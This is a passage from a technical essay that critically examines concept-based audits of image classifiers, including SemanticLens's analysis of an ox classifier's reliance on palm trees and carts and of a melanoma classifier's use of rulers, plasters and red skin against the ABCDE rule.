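To learn how a concept in the picture affects the output, the tester has to change the picture, for instance by removing the watermark from the safe, and see whether the output changes. Neither relevance nor ablation shows this effect. The tester doesn't need to examine any neurons for this test, but an audit of neurons can suggest which changes to try.

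### TCAV and linear probes

Before testers began auditing individual neurons, they usually started with a concept and collected pictures of it. A linear probe trained on these pictures can show whether a layer contains information about the concept but, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, not whether the network uses that information.

TCAV goes one step further. It also trains a linear classifier to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The direction $v_C$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept in the layer. For an image $x$ with activations $h(x)$ and a class score $y$, TCAV then computes how quickly the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

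$$S_C(x)=\nabla_h\,y(h(x))\cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which $S_C$ is positive. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", it should be close to 1.

Sensitivity differs from contribution. A network might raise its "ox" score sharply in response to snow, but if no picture of an ox contains snow, snow contributes nothing to those predictions. Relevance accounts for this because it includes the activation. Sensitivity can still be useful to a tester because it may indicate a problem with pictures missing from the test set.

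TCAV and probes test only concepts that someone has thought of, and Dreyer and colleagues claim that SemanticLens closes this gap. Its advantage comes from the highly relevant neurons that match nothing on its lists of valid and spurious concepts. People write those lists too, so a neuron that does match can only confirm or contradict what the tester already had in mind.

### The steps of the audit

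An audit with SemanticLens examines one class at a time:

1. The tester writes a list of valid concepts for the class and a list of spurious ones.
2. The software computes every neuron's relevance for the class on the test images and discards neurons whose highest relevance is below a cutoff.
3. It computes how well each remaining neuron matches the two lists.
4. The tester looks at the crops for neurons that match neither list and may add new concepts.
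5. The tester runs the network on pictures that show only spurious concepts.

For step 3, the software takes the best alignment score on each list, where the alignment score is the neuron's similarity to a concept minus its similarity to an empty prompt:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}}=\max_{q\in V_{\text{valid}}}\big[s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_q)-s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_\varnothing)\big],\qquad a_k^{\text{spur}}=\max_{q\in V_{\text{spur}}}\big[s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_q)-s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_\varnothing)\big]$$

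Here $\vartheta_k$ is the neuron's embedding, and $V_{\text{valid}}$ and $V_{\text{spur}}$ are the two lists. Dreyer and colleagues say that every relevant neuron should ideally have a valid score above zero and a spurious score below zero. They treat a spurious score above zero as a sign of potentially harmful behaviour.

The table shows three invented neurons for the class "ox". Each has a similarity of 0.17 to the empty prompt.

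| Neuron | Best valid concept | Best spurious concept | Valid score | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | curved horns, 0.26 | grassland, 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | wide muzzle, 0.16 | palm tree, 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| C | legs, 0.15 | mud, 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

B is clearly suspicious, and a person needs to look at C. A almost certainly detects horns, but it falls short of the ideal because some of its crops show a little grass. Dreyer and colleagues plot the two scores as a position on a chart, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

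### Oxen, carts and palm trees

For their main example, Dreyer and colleagues audited how ResNet50v2 recognises oxen. They listed 16 valid concepts, including "hooves", "thick neck" and "brown coat", and 19 spurious ones, including "savanna", "straw", "cart" and "copyright watermark". They kept only neurons in the last layer whose relevance for "ox" reached 2.8% on at least one test image.

Some of these neurons matched valid concepts such as curved horns and short, rough fur. Others matched "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person". The researchers trace these to the training pictures, which show farmers ploughing with oxen, palm trees in the background and watermarks across the image. The same neurons are highly relevant for other classes. The palm-tree neuron is relevant for "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks", and the "Indian person" neuron for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

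Three of the spurious concepts, "Indian person", "palm tree" and "watermark", were not on the researchers' original list. The researchers identified them by looking at the images after an earlier version of the analysis had left several relevant neurons unmatched. This is the best argument for the method in the ox example, because a test limited to the original concepts would have missed all three. However, the final chart does not compare the network with a specification written in advance, because the researchers adapted the lists to what they had found.

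The preprint gives the number 179 to both the "Indian person" neuron and the "long fur" neuron. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the same neuron may respond to both concepts. The difference matters because "long fur" is on the valid list and "Indian person" is on the spurious one. When CRP was used to trace the "long fur" neuron's relevance to the layer below, it led to a grass neuron, and Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the "long fur" neuron detects long-furred animals on green grass. This link shows that a neuron with a valid label can depend on a spurious concept one layer down.

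To test whether the spurious concepts affect the output, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures meant to show these concepts without an ox. They compared the network's "ox" outputs for these pictures and for real photographs of oxen using the AUC, which here is the probability that a real ox gets a higher output than a generated picture. The AUC was above 0.98 for pictures of a person, a palm tree or a cart alone. It fell to 0.91 for pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for more than half of these pictures.

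When the researchers replaced the palm trees with a savanna, the AUC fell below 0.9 for both ResNet50v2 and a VGG-16 that they audited in the same way. With palm trees, ResNet50v2 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, which matches the audit, where the researchers had found a relevant palm-tree neuron only in ResNet50v2. This is the strongest evidence in the ox example that relevance can predict how a concept affects the output, but it is a single comparison between two networks.

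The high AUCs for single concepts show that the model does not confuse a palm tree alone with an ox, but the palm tree could still raise a very low "ox" score to a moderately low one without changing the AUC much. The top-five result is also hard to interpret without a comparison. ImageNet has no general class for people and no class for palm trees, so other classes must fill the top five, and "ox" is a plausible one because oxen pull carts. An image generator might even add an ox to such a scene. Pictures of a person pulling a cart down a snowy street would have been a useful control.

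The test also covers only cases where the network classifies an image as an ox when there is none. A network that relies on palm trees and carts may fail to recognise an ox in a barn. Testing this would require photographs of oxen without their usual surroundings.

The AUC test comes from earlier work by Neuhaus and colleagues, who collected pictures containing only spurious features for 100 ImageNet classes. They had found these features by manually inspecting and labelling directions in the activations of one ResNet50. They then search other classifiers for directions that activate on the same images, which avoids repeating the labelling for each network.

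### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 further classes, including "harvestman", "zebra", "castle" and "steel drum". For each class, they listed about 12 to 16 valid concepts and compared them with the neurons most relevant for that class. In every class, at least one of these neurons matched no valid concept. The researchers report that the network used spurious or background concepts in every class, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an African American person for "steel drum".

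The network plausibly uses such neurons, since snow shovels usually appear with snow. But the 26 classes were not tested with generated pictures, so the result is about how the network uses these neurons, not how snow or children affect its answers.

The criterion is also very strict, because a single unmatched neuron makes a class fail. Suppose each class has ten relevant neurons, all of them valid, and the software correctly matches each neuron 80% of the time. It would match all ten only about 11% of the time, so about 23 of the 26 classes would fail from labelling errors alone. The specific examples are therefore more informative than the fact that all 26 classes failed.

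### How the lists affect the verdict

The lists treat surroundings inconsistently. The valid concepts for "red fox" include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", although snow is spurious for "shovel" and grassland is spurious for "ox". "Open water view" is valid for "pier", while "water" is spurious for "ox". A neuron that detects only snow would probably match "running through snow" well enough to count as valid evidence for a fox.

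There are reasons to allow some context, since people also use surroundings to recognise things, and a pier without water would be hard to identify. Context helps when the pictures people give the classifier have the same surroundings as those in training, and becomes a problem when they don't. Software can't decide what the network may use or where people will use the classifier, so a specification should state both. It would be clearer if it separated parts of the object, typical surroundings and things the network must never use, such as a person's skin colour.

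The length of the lists matters too. The software takes the best match on each list, and a longer list gives a neuron more chances to match something by accident. If an unrelated concept has a 5% chance of scoring above zero, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ unrelated concepts does so is

$$1-0.95^n$$

This is 23% for a list of five concepts, 56% for 16 and 92% for 50. Real concepts overlap, so the true increase is smaller, but a tester could still make a network look better by adding phrases to the valid list. A simple safeguard would be to replace each list with the same number of random concepts and count how many neurons match those.

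CLIP may also match an image to something that is not in it. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on classifiers that base their decisions on concept scores, cites Kazmierczak and colleagues' finding that absent concepts suggested by a scene can score about as high as concepts that are present. A crop showing only a yoke might therefore match "cart", and the neuron would then count as spurious even though it might respond to the ox's neck.

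The relevance cutoff affects which neurons are tested. In ResNet50v2, one neuron reached 60.8% of the relevance for an ox picture, while the highest share in VGG-16 was 8.0%. A cutoff of 2.8% removes little of importance when a few neurons dominate. When relevance is spread across many neurons, however, fifty neurons with 2% each could account for the whole score, and the cutoff would discard them all. Adding up the relevance of all discarded neurons would show how much of the decision the audit leaves out.

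Scoring neurons by their highest relevance on any test image can make a neuron that matters in one unusual photograph look more important than one that contributes a little to every prediction. Average relevance over the class's images would show how much each neuron typically contributes, and the tester could report both measures.

Wider and more accurate networks generally matched the valid concepts better. VGG-16 did worse partly because many of its neurons were polysemantic or abstract and matched neither the valid nor the spurious concepts. A network can therefore do well in the audit because its neurons are easy to name, even if it relies on surroundings as much as another network. On the savanna pictures, ResNet50v2 and VGG-16 both had an AUC below 0.9, even though their neurons differed in how well they matched the listed concepts. Dreyer and colleagues leave it to future work to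 test whether alignment scores correlate with actual misbehaviour.

### An audit of CLIP

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied a similar audit to CLIP, the kind of model that supplies the embeddings for SemanticLens. They classified pictures with CLIP by comparing a picture's embedding $x$ with the embedding $t$ of a class name. CLIP's neurons are often hard to interpret, so they trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 latents on the output of its last transformer block and audited the latents instead.

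They defined a latent's relevance as the change in the similarity $y$ between picture and class name when its activation $a_j$ is set to zero, and estimated it from the slope of the output:

$$R_j=y(x,t)-y(x,t)\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y(x,t)}{\partial a_j}$$

The estimate avoids rerunning the model for every latent, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with the latent's activation. If an output rises until the activation reaches 1 and then stays level, its slope at an activation of 3 is zero. The formula would then give the latent no relevance, even though removing it would undo the whole rise.

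The researchers therefore checked the estimate by ablation on 5,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. They switched off latents in order of estimated relevance and, in a second test, switched them back on in the same order. They report that, of six orderings including a random one, theirs produced the fastest fall and recovery. This is good evidence that the relevance scores reflect what the model uses, at least for latents this close to the output.

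Most latents had low clarity, meaning that the pictures that activated them most had little in common. However, clarity correlated with activation strength (0.75), and strong activations tend to go with high relevance. The most relevant latents may therefore be clearer than average, which would make an audit that focuses on them easier.

One way to find unexpected concepts was to select latents that had high relevance but a low alignment score with every name on a long list of ImageNet classes. This led to latents for "clipart", "game rendering" and "US states". These latents are not necessarily faults, since the list had no names for them.

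The other way needs no list of concepts. For every class, the researchers recorded each latent's relevance on training pictures and computed its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. For a new picture, they then calculated

$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

and flagged latents with $z$ above 3. They applied this to pictures that did not belong to the class but that CLIP confidently assigned to it.

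The rule assumes that relevance is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for latents that are usually inactive. Suppose a latent has the same relevance on a share $p$ of the class's training pictures and zero on the rest. Whenever it is active, its $z$ is

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This exceeds 3 if $p$ is below 10%, so the rule would flag almost any latent that is rarely relevant for the class, including harmless ones. It would also miss common shortcuts. For example, a palm-tree latent that was relevant in 30% of the training pictures of oxen would have a $z$ of only 1.5. Because the rule detects departures from training, it cannot replace a list of spurious concepts when the training pictures contain the shortcut.

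The researchers inspected the flagged latents by hand and identified more than 220 failure cases, which came from words with several meanings (such as "crane" for a bird or a machine), compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the picture, or spurious visual associations. CLIP was less affected by spurious associations than linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings, but it did considerably worse with ambiguous names and writing. Larger versions of CLIP did better, and more detailed prompts mainly reduced the failures caused by writing.

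These weaknesses also matter for audits that use CLIP to match neurons with concepts. A tester who puts "crane" on a list can't be sure which meaning the software will match, and crops may match a concept because of words written in them.

The same study found that a concept with a small share of the relevance can still have a large effect on accuracy. In a melanoma classifier built on CLIP embeddings, two latents for red or pink backgrounds had average relevances of 4.9% and 2.8%, but adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 20 percentage points.

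## Checking a skin-cancer classifier against the ABCDE rule

The main medical test of SemanticLens also concerned melanoma, which causes most deaths from skin cancer. Doctors already use the ABCDE rule to recognise melanoma, so Dreyer and colleagues could base their list of valid concepts on medical practice, whereas they had to come up with the list for oxen themselves.

### The rule and its purpose

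The ABCDE rule names five warning signs in a mole or other skin lesion. A stands for asymmetry, B for an irregular border, C for several colours, D for a diameter above 6 millimetres, and E for evolving, or changing over time.

Researchers at New York University introduced the first four letters in 1985, according to *A Novel Fuzzy Multilayer Perceptron (F-MLP) for the Detection of Irregularity*. They wanted a simple way for physicians, novice dermatologists and people without medical training to notice melanoma while it is still curable. The same paper gives a five-year survival rate of 94% for early invasive melanoma and 17% for melanoma that has spread to other parts of the body.

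People use the rule to decide whether to have a lesion examined. It leaves out much of what a specialist looks for, so a good classifier may also use other signs. Dermatologists often examine lesions with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows fine structures in the skin. In one version of the rule for dermatoscope images, D stands for "differential structures" instead of diameter. The ISIC photographs show lesions through a dermatoscope, but Dreyer and colleagues used the version with diameter.

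### The classifier and the source of its labels

The researchers trained a VGG-16 on the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion photographs to distinguish melanoma from all other diagnoses, which they grouped as "other". The "other" class includes ordinary moles and benign growths, but also basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, so a lesion classified as "other" may still be cancerous.

Training lasted 300 passes through the data and included the sparsity penalty that had made neurons clearer in the ImageNet experiments, but with a strength of $\lambda=1$ instead of 80. SemanticLens then represented each of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer by the 20 test-image crops that activated it most.

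A general-purpose CLIP model would have been a poor choice for embedding these crops. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, had such models classify skin lesions by comparing images with descriptions of each diagnosis. OpenAI's CLIP averaged 35.9% accuracy over five datasets and an OpenCLIP model averaged 36.1%, both below the 37.9% that guessing would have given.

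Yang and colleagues therefore made their own model, WhyLesionCLIP, which Dreyer and colleagues used for the audit. They built it as follows:

1. They took 56,590 ISIC images. No collection of skin-lesion images with written descriptions was available, so they had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, write a clinical report for each image.
2. A language model reduced each report to short findings, which gave 438,000 pairs of image and text, or about eight per image.
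3. They trained the OpenCLIP model further on these pairs for ten passes, using CLIP's usual objective of matching images with their texts.

According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for WhyLesionCLIP*, the model significantly outperforms earlier medical CLIP models on skin lesions. When Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings, WhyLesionCLIP averaged 82.8%, slightly above the original OpenCLIP model's 81.2%. This small gain suggests that the extra training mainly improved the match between images and words, which SemanticLens needs for labelling.

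According to the model card, WhyLesionCLIP may also have learned shortcuts, such as telling patients apart instead of diseases, and should not be used for diagnosis or treatment. Another weakness is that GPT-4V wrote the texts it learned from, so when SemanticLens labels a neuron "irregular streaks", the label ultimately depends on how GPT-4V described similar pictures. If GPT-4V called most dark lesions asymmetric, WhyLesionCLIP would probably learn to do so too. Yang and colleagues think the lack of expert descriptions held back their own skin-lesion classifier.

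A tester could check the melanoma audit by repeating it with a model trained on medical texts about skin and seeing which labels change. AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* describes a 2024 dermatology model that draws on medical literature. Its developers recommend it for auditing. *Derm1M* (2025) presents a much larger dataset of skin images and texts, partly taken from captions in PubMed articles.

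### Rulers, plasters and red skin

Dreyer and colleagues found neurons that matched "blue-white veil" (a hazy, bluish-white area over part of a lesion) and "irregular streaks", both signs of melanoma. Another matched "regular border", a sign that a lesion is benign. Other neurons responded to things that should play no part in the diagnosis: measurement scale bars (neuron 403), blue plasters (neuron 508) and red skin (neuron 272).

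The network relied heavily on these spurious neurons. Red skin and blue plasters had high relevance for "other", while scale bars were slightly more relevant for "melanoma". No melanoma picture in the test set showed a plaster or red skin. If the training pictures were similar, the network could learn to treat a plaster as evidence against melanoma, which would be dangerous for a patient who had one next to a melanoma. Scale bars may be more relevant for "melanoma" because doctors tend to measure lesions that already look suspicious, though Dreyer and colleagues do not test this.

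The researchers had taken their list of spurious concepts from earlier studies, so these artefacts were already known, unlike the palm trees in the ox example. The audit showed that this network had neurons for the artefacts and used those neurons, and it led the researchers to the pictures responsible.

The accuracy of the labels is also unclear. The benchmark for SemanticLens covered only ImageNet classifiers and relied on generated images, which the researchers could not use here because Stable Diffusion was not available for skin lesions. In that benchmark, SemanticLens also often performed worse than the other methods on VGG networks, the type used here. A dermatologist would need to confirm labels such as irregular streaks, although anyone can check whether a set of crops shows rulers.

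### Removing neurons and retraining

The researchers tried two ways of making the network ignore the artefacts. In the first, pruning, they switched off the 40 of 512 neurons they had labelled as spurious and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The second was to retrain the network. They first used the images that activated the spurious neurons to find and remove data with artefacts. During retraining, they pasted hand-made artefacts onto randomly chosen training pictures. If plasters appear equally often on melanomas and other lesions, a plaster no longer helps the network predict the class.

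To test the repairs, they added artefacts to clean test pictures. For red skin, they laid a uniform reddish colour over the whole picture at 30% opacity. With $r$, $g$ and $b$ for a pixel's red, green and blue values, the new values are

$$r'=0.7r+0.3\cdot 231,\qquad g'=0.7g+0.3\cdot 128,\qquad b'=0.7b+0.3\cdot 151$$

A light brown pixel with values (180, 140, 120) becomes roughly (195, 136, 129), which is pinker. The added colour is the average of test images with red skin.

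For rulers and plasters, they copied the object from a real test picture $A$ into a clean picture $D$:

$$D'=D\circ(1-M)+A\circ M$$

The mask $M$ is close to 1 over the object and close to 0 elsewhere, and the circle means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The researchers made the mask by blurring a map of the object's location, which came from a linear classifier trained to recognise the object in the network's activations.

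Pruning only slightly reduced the effect of the artefacts. After pruning, the red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20 percentage points. Retraining strongly reduced the network's sensitivity to all three artefacts.

Pruning probably failed because many of the remaining 472 neurons respond a little to redness, though not enough to be labeled "red skin". Pruning also didn't change the earlier layers, which pass on information about redness.

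The red tint made the network mistake other lesions for melanomas, which is also surprising because the red-skin concept was strong evidence for "other". The tint should have made the network miss melanomas, as it did in the classifier built on CLIP. One possible reason is that the tint also covers the lesion, where red can be a sign of melanoma. Another is that pruning removed the neurons in which red skin was evidence for "other" and left those in which redness was evidence for melanoma. The preprint may also name the wrong class. If it is correct, relevance scores identified which concept mattered but would have led a tester to predict the wrong kind of mistake.

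On clean test pictures, accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Dreyer and colleagues say that both repairs improved accuracy but give only this pair of numbers in their text, so it is unclear which repaired network reached 72.8%. The gain is small, equal to five or six more correct answers if the clean test set had 400 melanomas. The researchers had also used test pictures to decide what each neuron detects, which may slightly favour the pruned network. Even at 72.8%, the network misses more than a quarter of melanomas, so the repairs did not make it a good diagnostic tool.

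Retraining requires more computation and produces new neurons, which the first audit doesn't describe. The researchers also tested the retrained network only on the kinds of artefact they already knew about, so it may still rely on something they didn't list. However, a developer doesn't need to know which neurons detect rulers to retrain a network with pasted rulers. For this kind of repair, the audit mainly helps the developer decide which artefacts to paste and which training pictures to remove.

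### What following the rule would mean

Fraunhofer HHI uses adherence to the ABCDE rule to illustrate how SemanticLens can compare a model's reasoning with expectations. To make the comparison, the researchers turned each letter into a list of phrases, which changed the meaning of several letters.

| Letter | Number of phrases | Examples | Can one photograph show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | "asymmetric lesion", "atypical pigment network", "ulcer" | Yes, if it includes the whole lesion |
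| B | 14 | "ragged border", "notched border" | Yes |
| C | 24 | "multicolored", "blue-white veil", "shades of brown" | Yes |
| D | 8 | "large lesion", "larger than 6mm" | Only with a scale |
| E | 10 | "growing", "bleeding", "crusty surface" | No |

E (evolving) is the clearest problem, because a single photograph cannot show whether a lesion has changed over several months. The list includes "changing" and "growing", but also surface features such as "crusty", "scaly" and "warty". These features may result from change, but a lesion can also have been warty for years. A network can therefore have a neuron that recognises crusts without using evolution.

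D has a similar problem, because a small lesion photographed from close up can fill as much of the picture as a large one photographed from further away. The researchers also resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A neuron labelled "large lesion" might therefore detect lesions that fill the frame, whatever their actual size. Cropping makes this worse because it removes some of the surroundings that would help to judge size.

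A visible scale would solve the problem, but the researchers put "ruler" and "measurement scale bar" on the spurious list. This is reasonable if the network only detects that a ruler is present. But a network that measured lesions would also need to detect the scale, and the audit would count the neurons it used for this as faults. In one published example of the text used to train WhyLesionCLIP, GPT-4V estimated the lesion's size from the scale in the picture. If this happened often, WhyLesionCLIP might associate rulers with phrases about diameter.

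People with medical training have faced the same limits. Two medical students who reviewed concepts for Yang and colleagues judged that a single image could not show whether a lesion was larger than 6 millimetres or had changed in size. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two experienced dermatologists assessed 100 melanoma pictures for asymmetry, border and colour. They did not grade evolution, and they also left out diameter because most pictures had no scale.

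Even the letters that a photograph can show are hard to check. The rule's C refers to several colours in one lesion, but the list includes single colours such as "blue color" and "shades of brown". Many harmless moles are brown, so a neuron that detects ordinary brown moles could match a phrase for melanoma. Under A, the list includes pigment networks and dots, which belong under "differential structures" in the other version of the rule. A crop of only part of a lesion also can't show whether the lesion's two halves match.

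Some phrases point to both classes. "Crystalline structures" appears under C and also among the signs of other lesions, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that it can indicate either melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. Other phrases have near-synonyms on the opposite list. "Crusty" and "scaly" count as E, while "scabbed" and "white scales" count as signs of other lesions. When nearly identical phrases support opposite diagnoses, a small difference in similarity can decide whether a neuron seems to follow the rule.

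The spurious list has the same problem. It includes "red skin" and "vascular skin", while the signs of other lesions include "vascular lesion" and "vascular blush". Redness around a lesion could be irrelevant in one patient and part of the diagnosis in another. A dermatologist may be able to tell which from the crops, but not from the phrase alone.

The audit therefore suggests that the network has neurons that resemble several signs associated with melanoma, and that it uses some of them. To show that the network follows the ABCDE rule, a tester would also need to change those signs and observe the output. For example, an editing model could make a smooth border ragged while leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and the melanoma score should then rise. Dreyer and colleagues ran such tests for artefacts, where the score should not change, but they did not report any for the five ABCDE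 signs.

### Building the concepts into the model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects more generally to explaining opaque models after training. She argues that developers should instead build models that people can understand when the decisions are high-stakes. An explanation added later simplifies the model, and it is wrong wherever the two differ. The pruning experiment illustrates this. The researchers removed the neurons that their explanation linked to red skin, but the network still reacted strongly to red.

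A common design for such a model is the concept bottleneck. One part of the model estimates how likely it is that a picture shows each of a fixed set of concepts, such as an irregular border. A second part uses only these estimates to make the diagnosis:

$$\hat y=f(\mathcal G(x))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\mathcal G$ estimates the concepts, and $f$ is usually a weighted sum. A doctor can read the weights to see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

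Yang and colleagues built a model of this kind, KnoBo, for skin lesions and chest X-rays. A language model searched medical texts and turned what it found into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the lesion asymmetric?". The researchers kept 150 questions for each kind of image. For each question, another language model labelled 2,000 clinical reports by whether they described the concept, and the researchers used these labels to train a small classifier that recognises the concept in images.

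The last step adds medical knowledge to the weights. For each concept and class, a language model decides whether the concept should count for the class (+1) or against it (−1). Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{N N_C}\,\big\|\tanh(W)-W_{\text{prior}}\big\|_1$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $W$ contains the weights, $W_{\text{prior}}$ contains the preferred signs, and $N$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of classes and concepts. The function tanh squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1. If an irregular border should count for malignancy, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the sum in the second term, while a weight of −1 adds 1.76. The model can still learn a weight that contradicts the medical texts, but only if this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

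To test for shortcuts, the researchers made datasets with a deliberate false association. In one, all the benign training pictures came from one hospital and all the malignant ones from another, and the test pictures reversed the pairing. A model that recognised the hospital instead of the disease would fail the test. Each row of the table gives the average accuracy of KnoBo and an ordinary vision transformer over five datasets.

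| Test | Vision transformer | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, false association as in training | 95.6% | 86.0% |
| Skin lesions, association reversed | 47.6% | 70.5% |
| Skin lesions, no deliberate association | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| X-rays, false association as in training | 96.7% | 89.7% |
| X-rays, association reversed | 17.0% | 58.8% |
| X-rays, no deliberate association | 70.2% | 73.1% |

KnoBo's results are good evidence that a concept bottleneck can make a model less dependent on shortcuts. In the test with two hospitals, the transformer's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 99.2% to 10.0%, while KnoBo's fell from 88.2% to 77.5%. KnoBo was also slightly more accurate than the transformer on ordinary X-ray datasets, so an interpretable model is not always less accurate. But on ordinary skin-lesion datasets, KnoBo was about six percentage points less accurate.

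A bottleneck also explains only part of the decision because, although the weighted sum is easy to read, each concept estimate comes from an opaque image network. A ruler in the picture might raise the estimate for "irregular border", and the doctor would see only the high value. KnoBo's lower accuracy with the associations reversed shows that some information about the hospital or patient group still affected its predictions. A tester might therefore want to audit the neurons behind the concept estimates as well.

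KnoBo's overall accuracy on skin lesions fell from 78.2% to 73.4% when the researchers replaced its trained concept classifiers with plain CLIP similarities between image and text. SemanticLens also relies on such similarities, though averaged over many crops, so this result is another reason to check its medical labels against expert judgment.

Developers can also add a bottleneck to a network they have already trained. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports that one such model for skin lesions gave large weights for malignancy to blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks. These weights agree with medical knowledge, but the paper warns that they may not show what causes the prediction. One version regains accuracy by adding a second, opaque prediction to the one based on concepts. When Yang and colleagues tested this version with the associations reversed,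 it did almost as badly as an ordinary network, averaging 52.0% on skin lesions. The network could still use the shortcut through the opaque part.

The best reply to Rudin is that opaque classifiers are already in use. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) notes that melanoma classifiers are entering dermatology practices and self-screening apps, although researchers and dermatologists have known little about what determines their predictions. Someone has to test these products even if future ones are easier to understand. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a model after training may have limits. As a compromise between the two positions, they also suggest training networks to have clearer neurons, as they did with the sparsity penalty.

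### Checks with doctors and in other fields

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) combined an image-based explanation method with dermatologists' judgment to study how classifiers distinguish melanomas from lesions that resemble them. The dermatologists interpret the visual evidence themselves, so the findings do not depend on a list of phrases or on GPT-4V's descriptions. However, experts' time is expensive, which makes it hard to repeat the work for every version of a classifier.

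The study with two dermatologists and 100 melanomas compared the areas where the dermatologists saw asymmetry, irregular borders or several colours with the areas that five explanation techniques highlighted as important for the network. This comparison can show whether a network relies on the right areas, but not what it detects there, because the same part of a lesion may have both an irregular border and an unusual colour.

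Doctors can also check each diagnosis as they receive it. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* describes a system that first predicts concepts related to the ABCDE rule and then bases its diagnosis on them. In one example, the system's diagnosis was wrong and did not fit its own prediction about symmetry. A doctor who noticed the mismatch would have a reason to look at the lesion again. Unlike an audit of neurons, which describes the classifier in general, such a system can warn a doctor about an individual patient.

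*Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* tests the rule by measuring how different features of dermatoscope images affect the performance of several networks, without labelling any neurons. It also tests the networks on a private collection with no images from ISIC. This matters because an artefact common in ISIC may be rare in another clinic's images.

Some artefacts are easier to find by comparing whole decisions than by labelling neurons. *Ensuring medical AI safety* examined a ResNet50 trained on ISIC 2019 by grouping melanoma pictures according to which pixels had influenced the network, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for aeroplanes. One group showed the black circle that the microscope leaves around a lesion. Grouping by pixels works well for artefacts that always appear in the same place. When the researchers grouped the pictures by the relevance of neurons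 instead, they found more complex patterns that depended less on position. They also applied their methods to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for which a tester could not use a model trained on photographs and captions.

In pathology, *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* tested whether a concept-based method could find a fault that the researchers had planted. They trained a network to recognise cancer in tissue images that contained an artificial feature linked to one class. Software then cut the images into patches, grouped patches that produced similar activations, and ranked the groups with TCAV. All the patches in the top group shared the planted feature, so an expert could see from them that the network was using something irrelevant to the diagnosis. The paper also notes that a high TCAV score alone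 does not indicate a fault, because real signs of cancer should score highly too.

The melanoma audit had no known answer to check its findings against. Researchers could provide one by planting a fault: they would train a skin-lesion classifier on pictures with an artificial mark on some of the melanomas, then give the classifier to a tester who doesn't know what the mark is. If the tester found the neurons that detect the mark, this would be much stronger evidence for the method than finding rulers and plasters that were already on the list.
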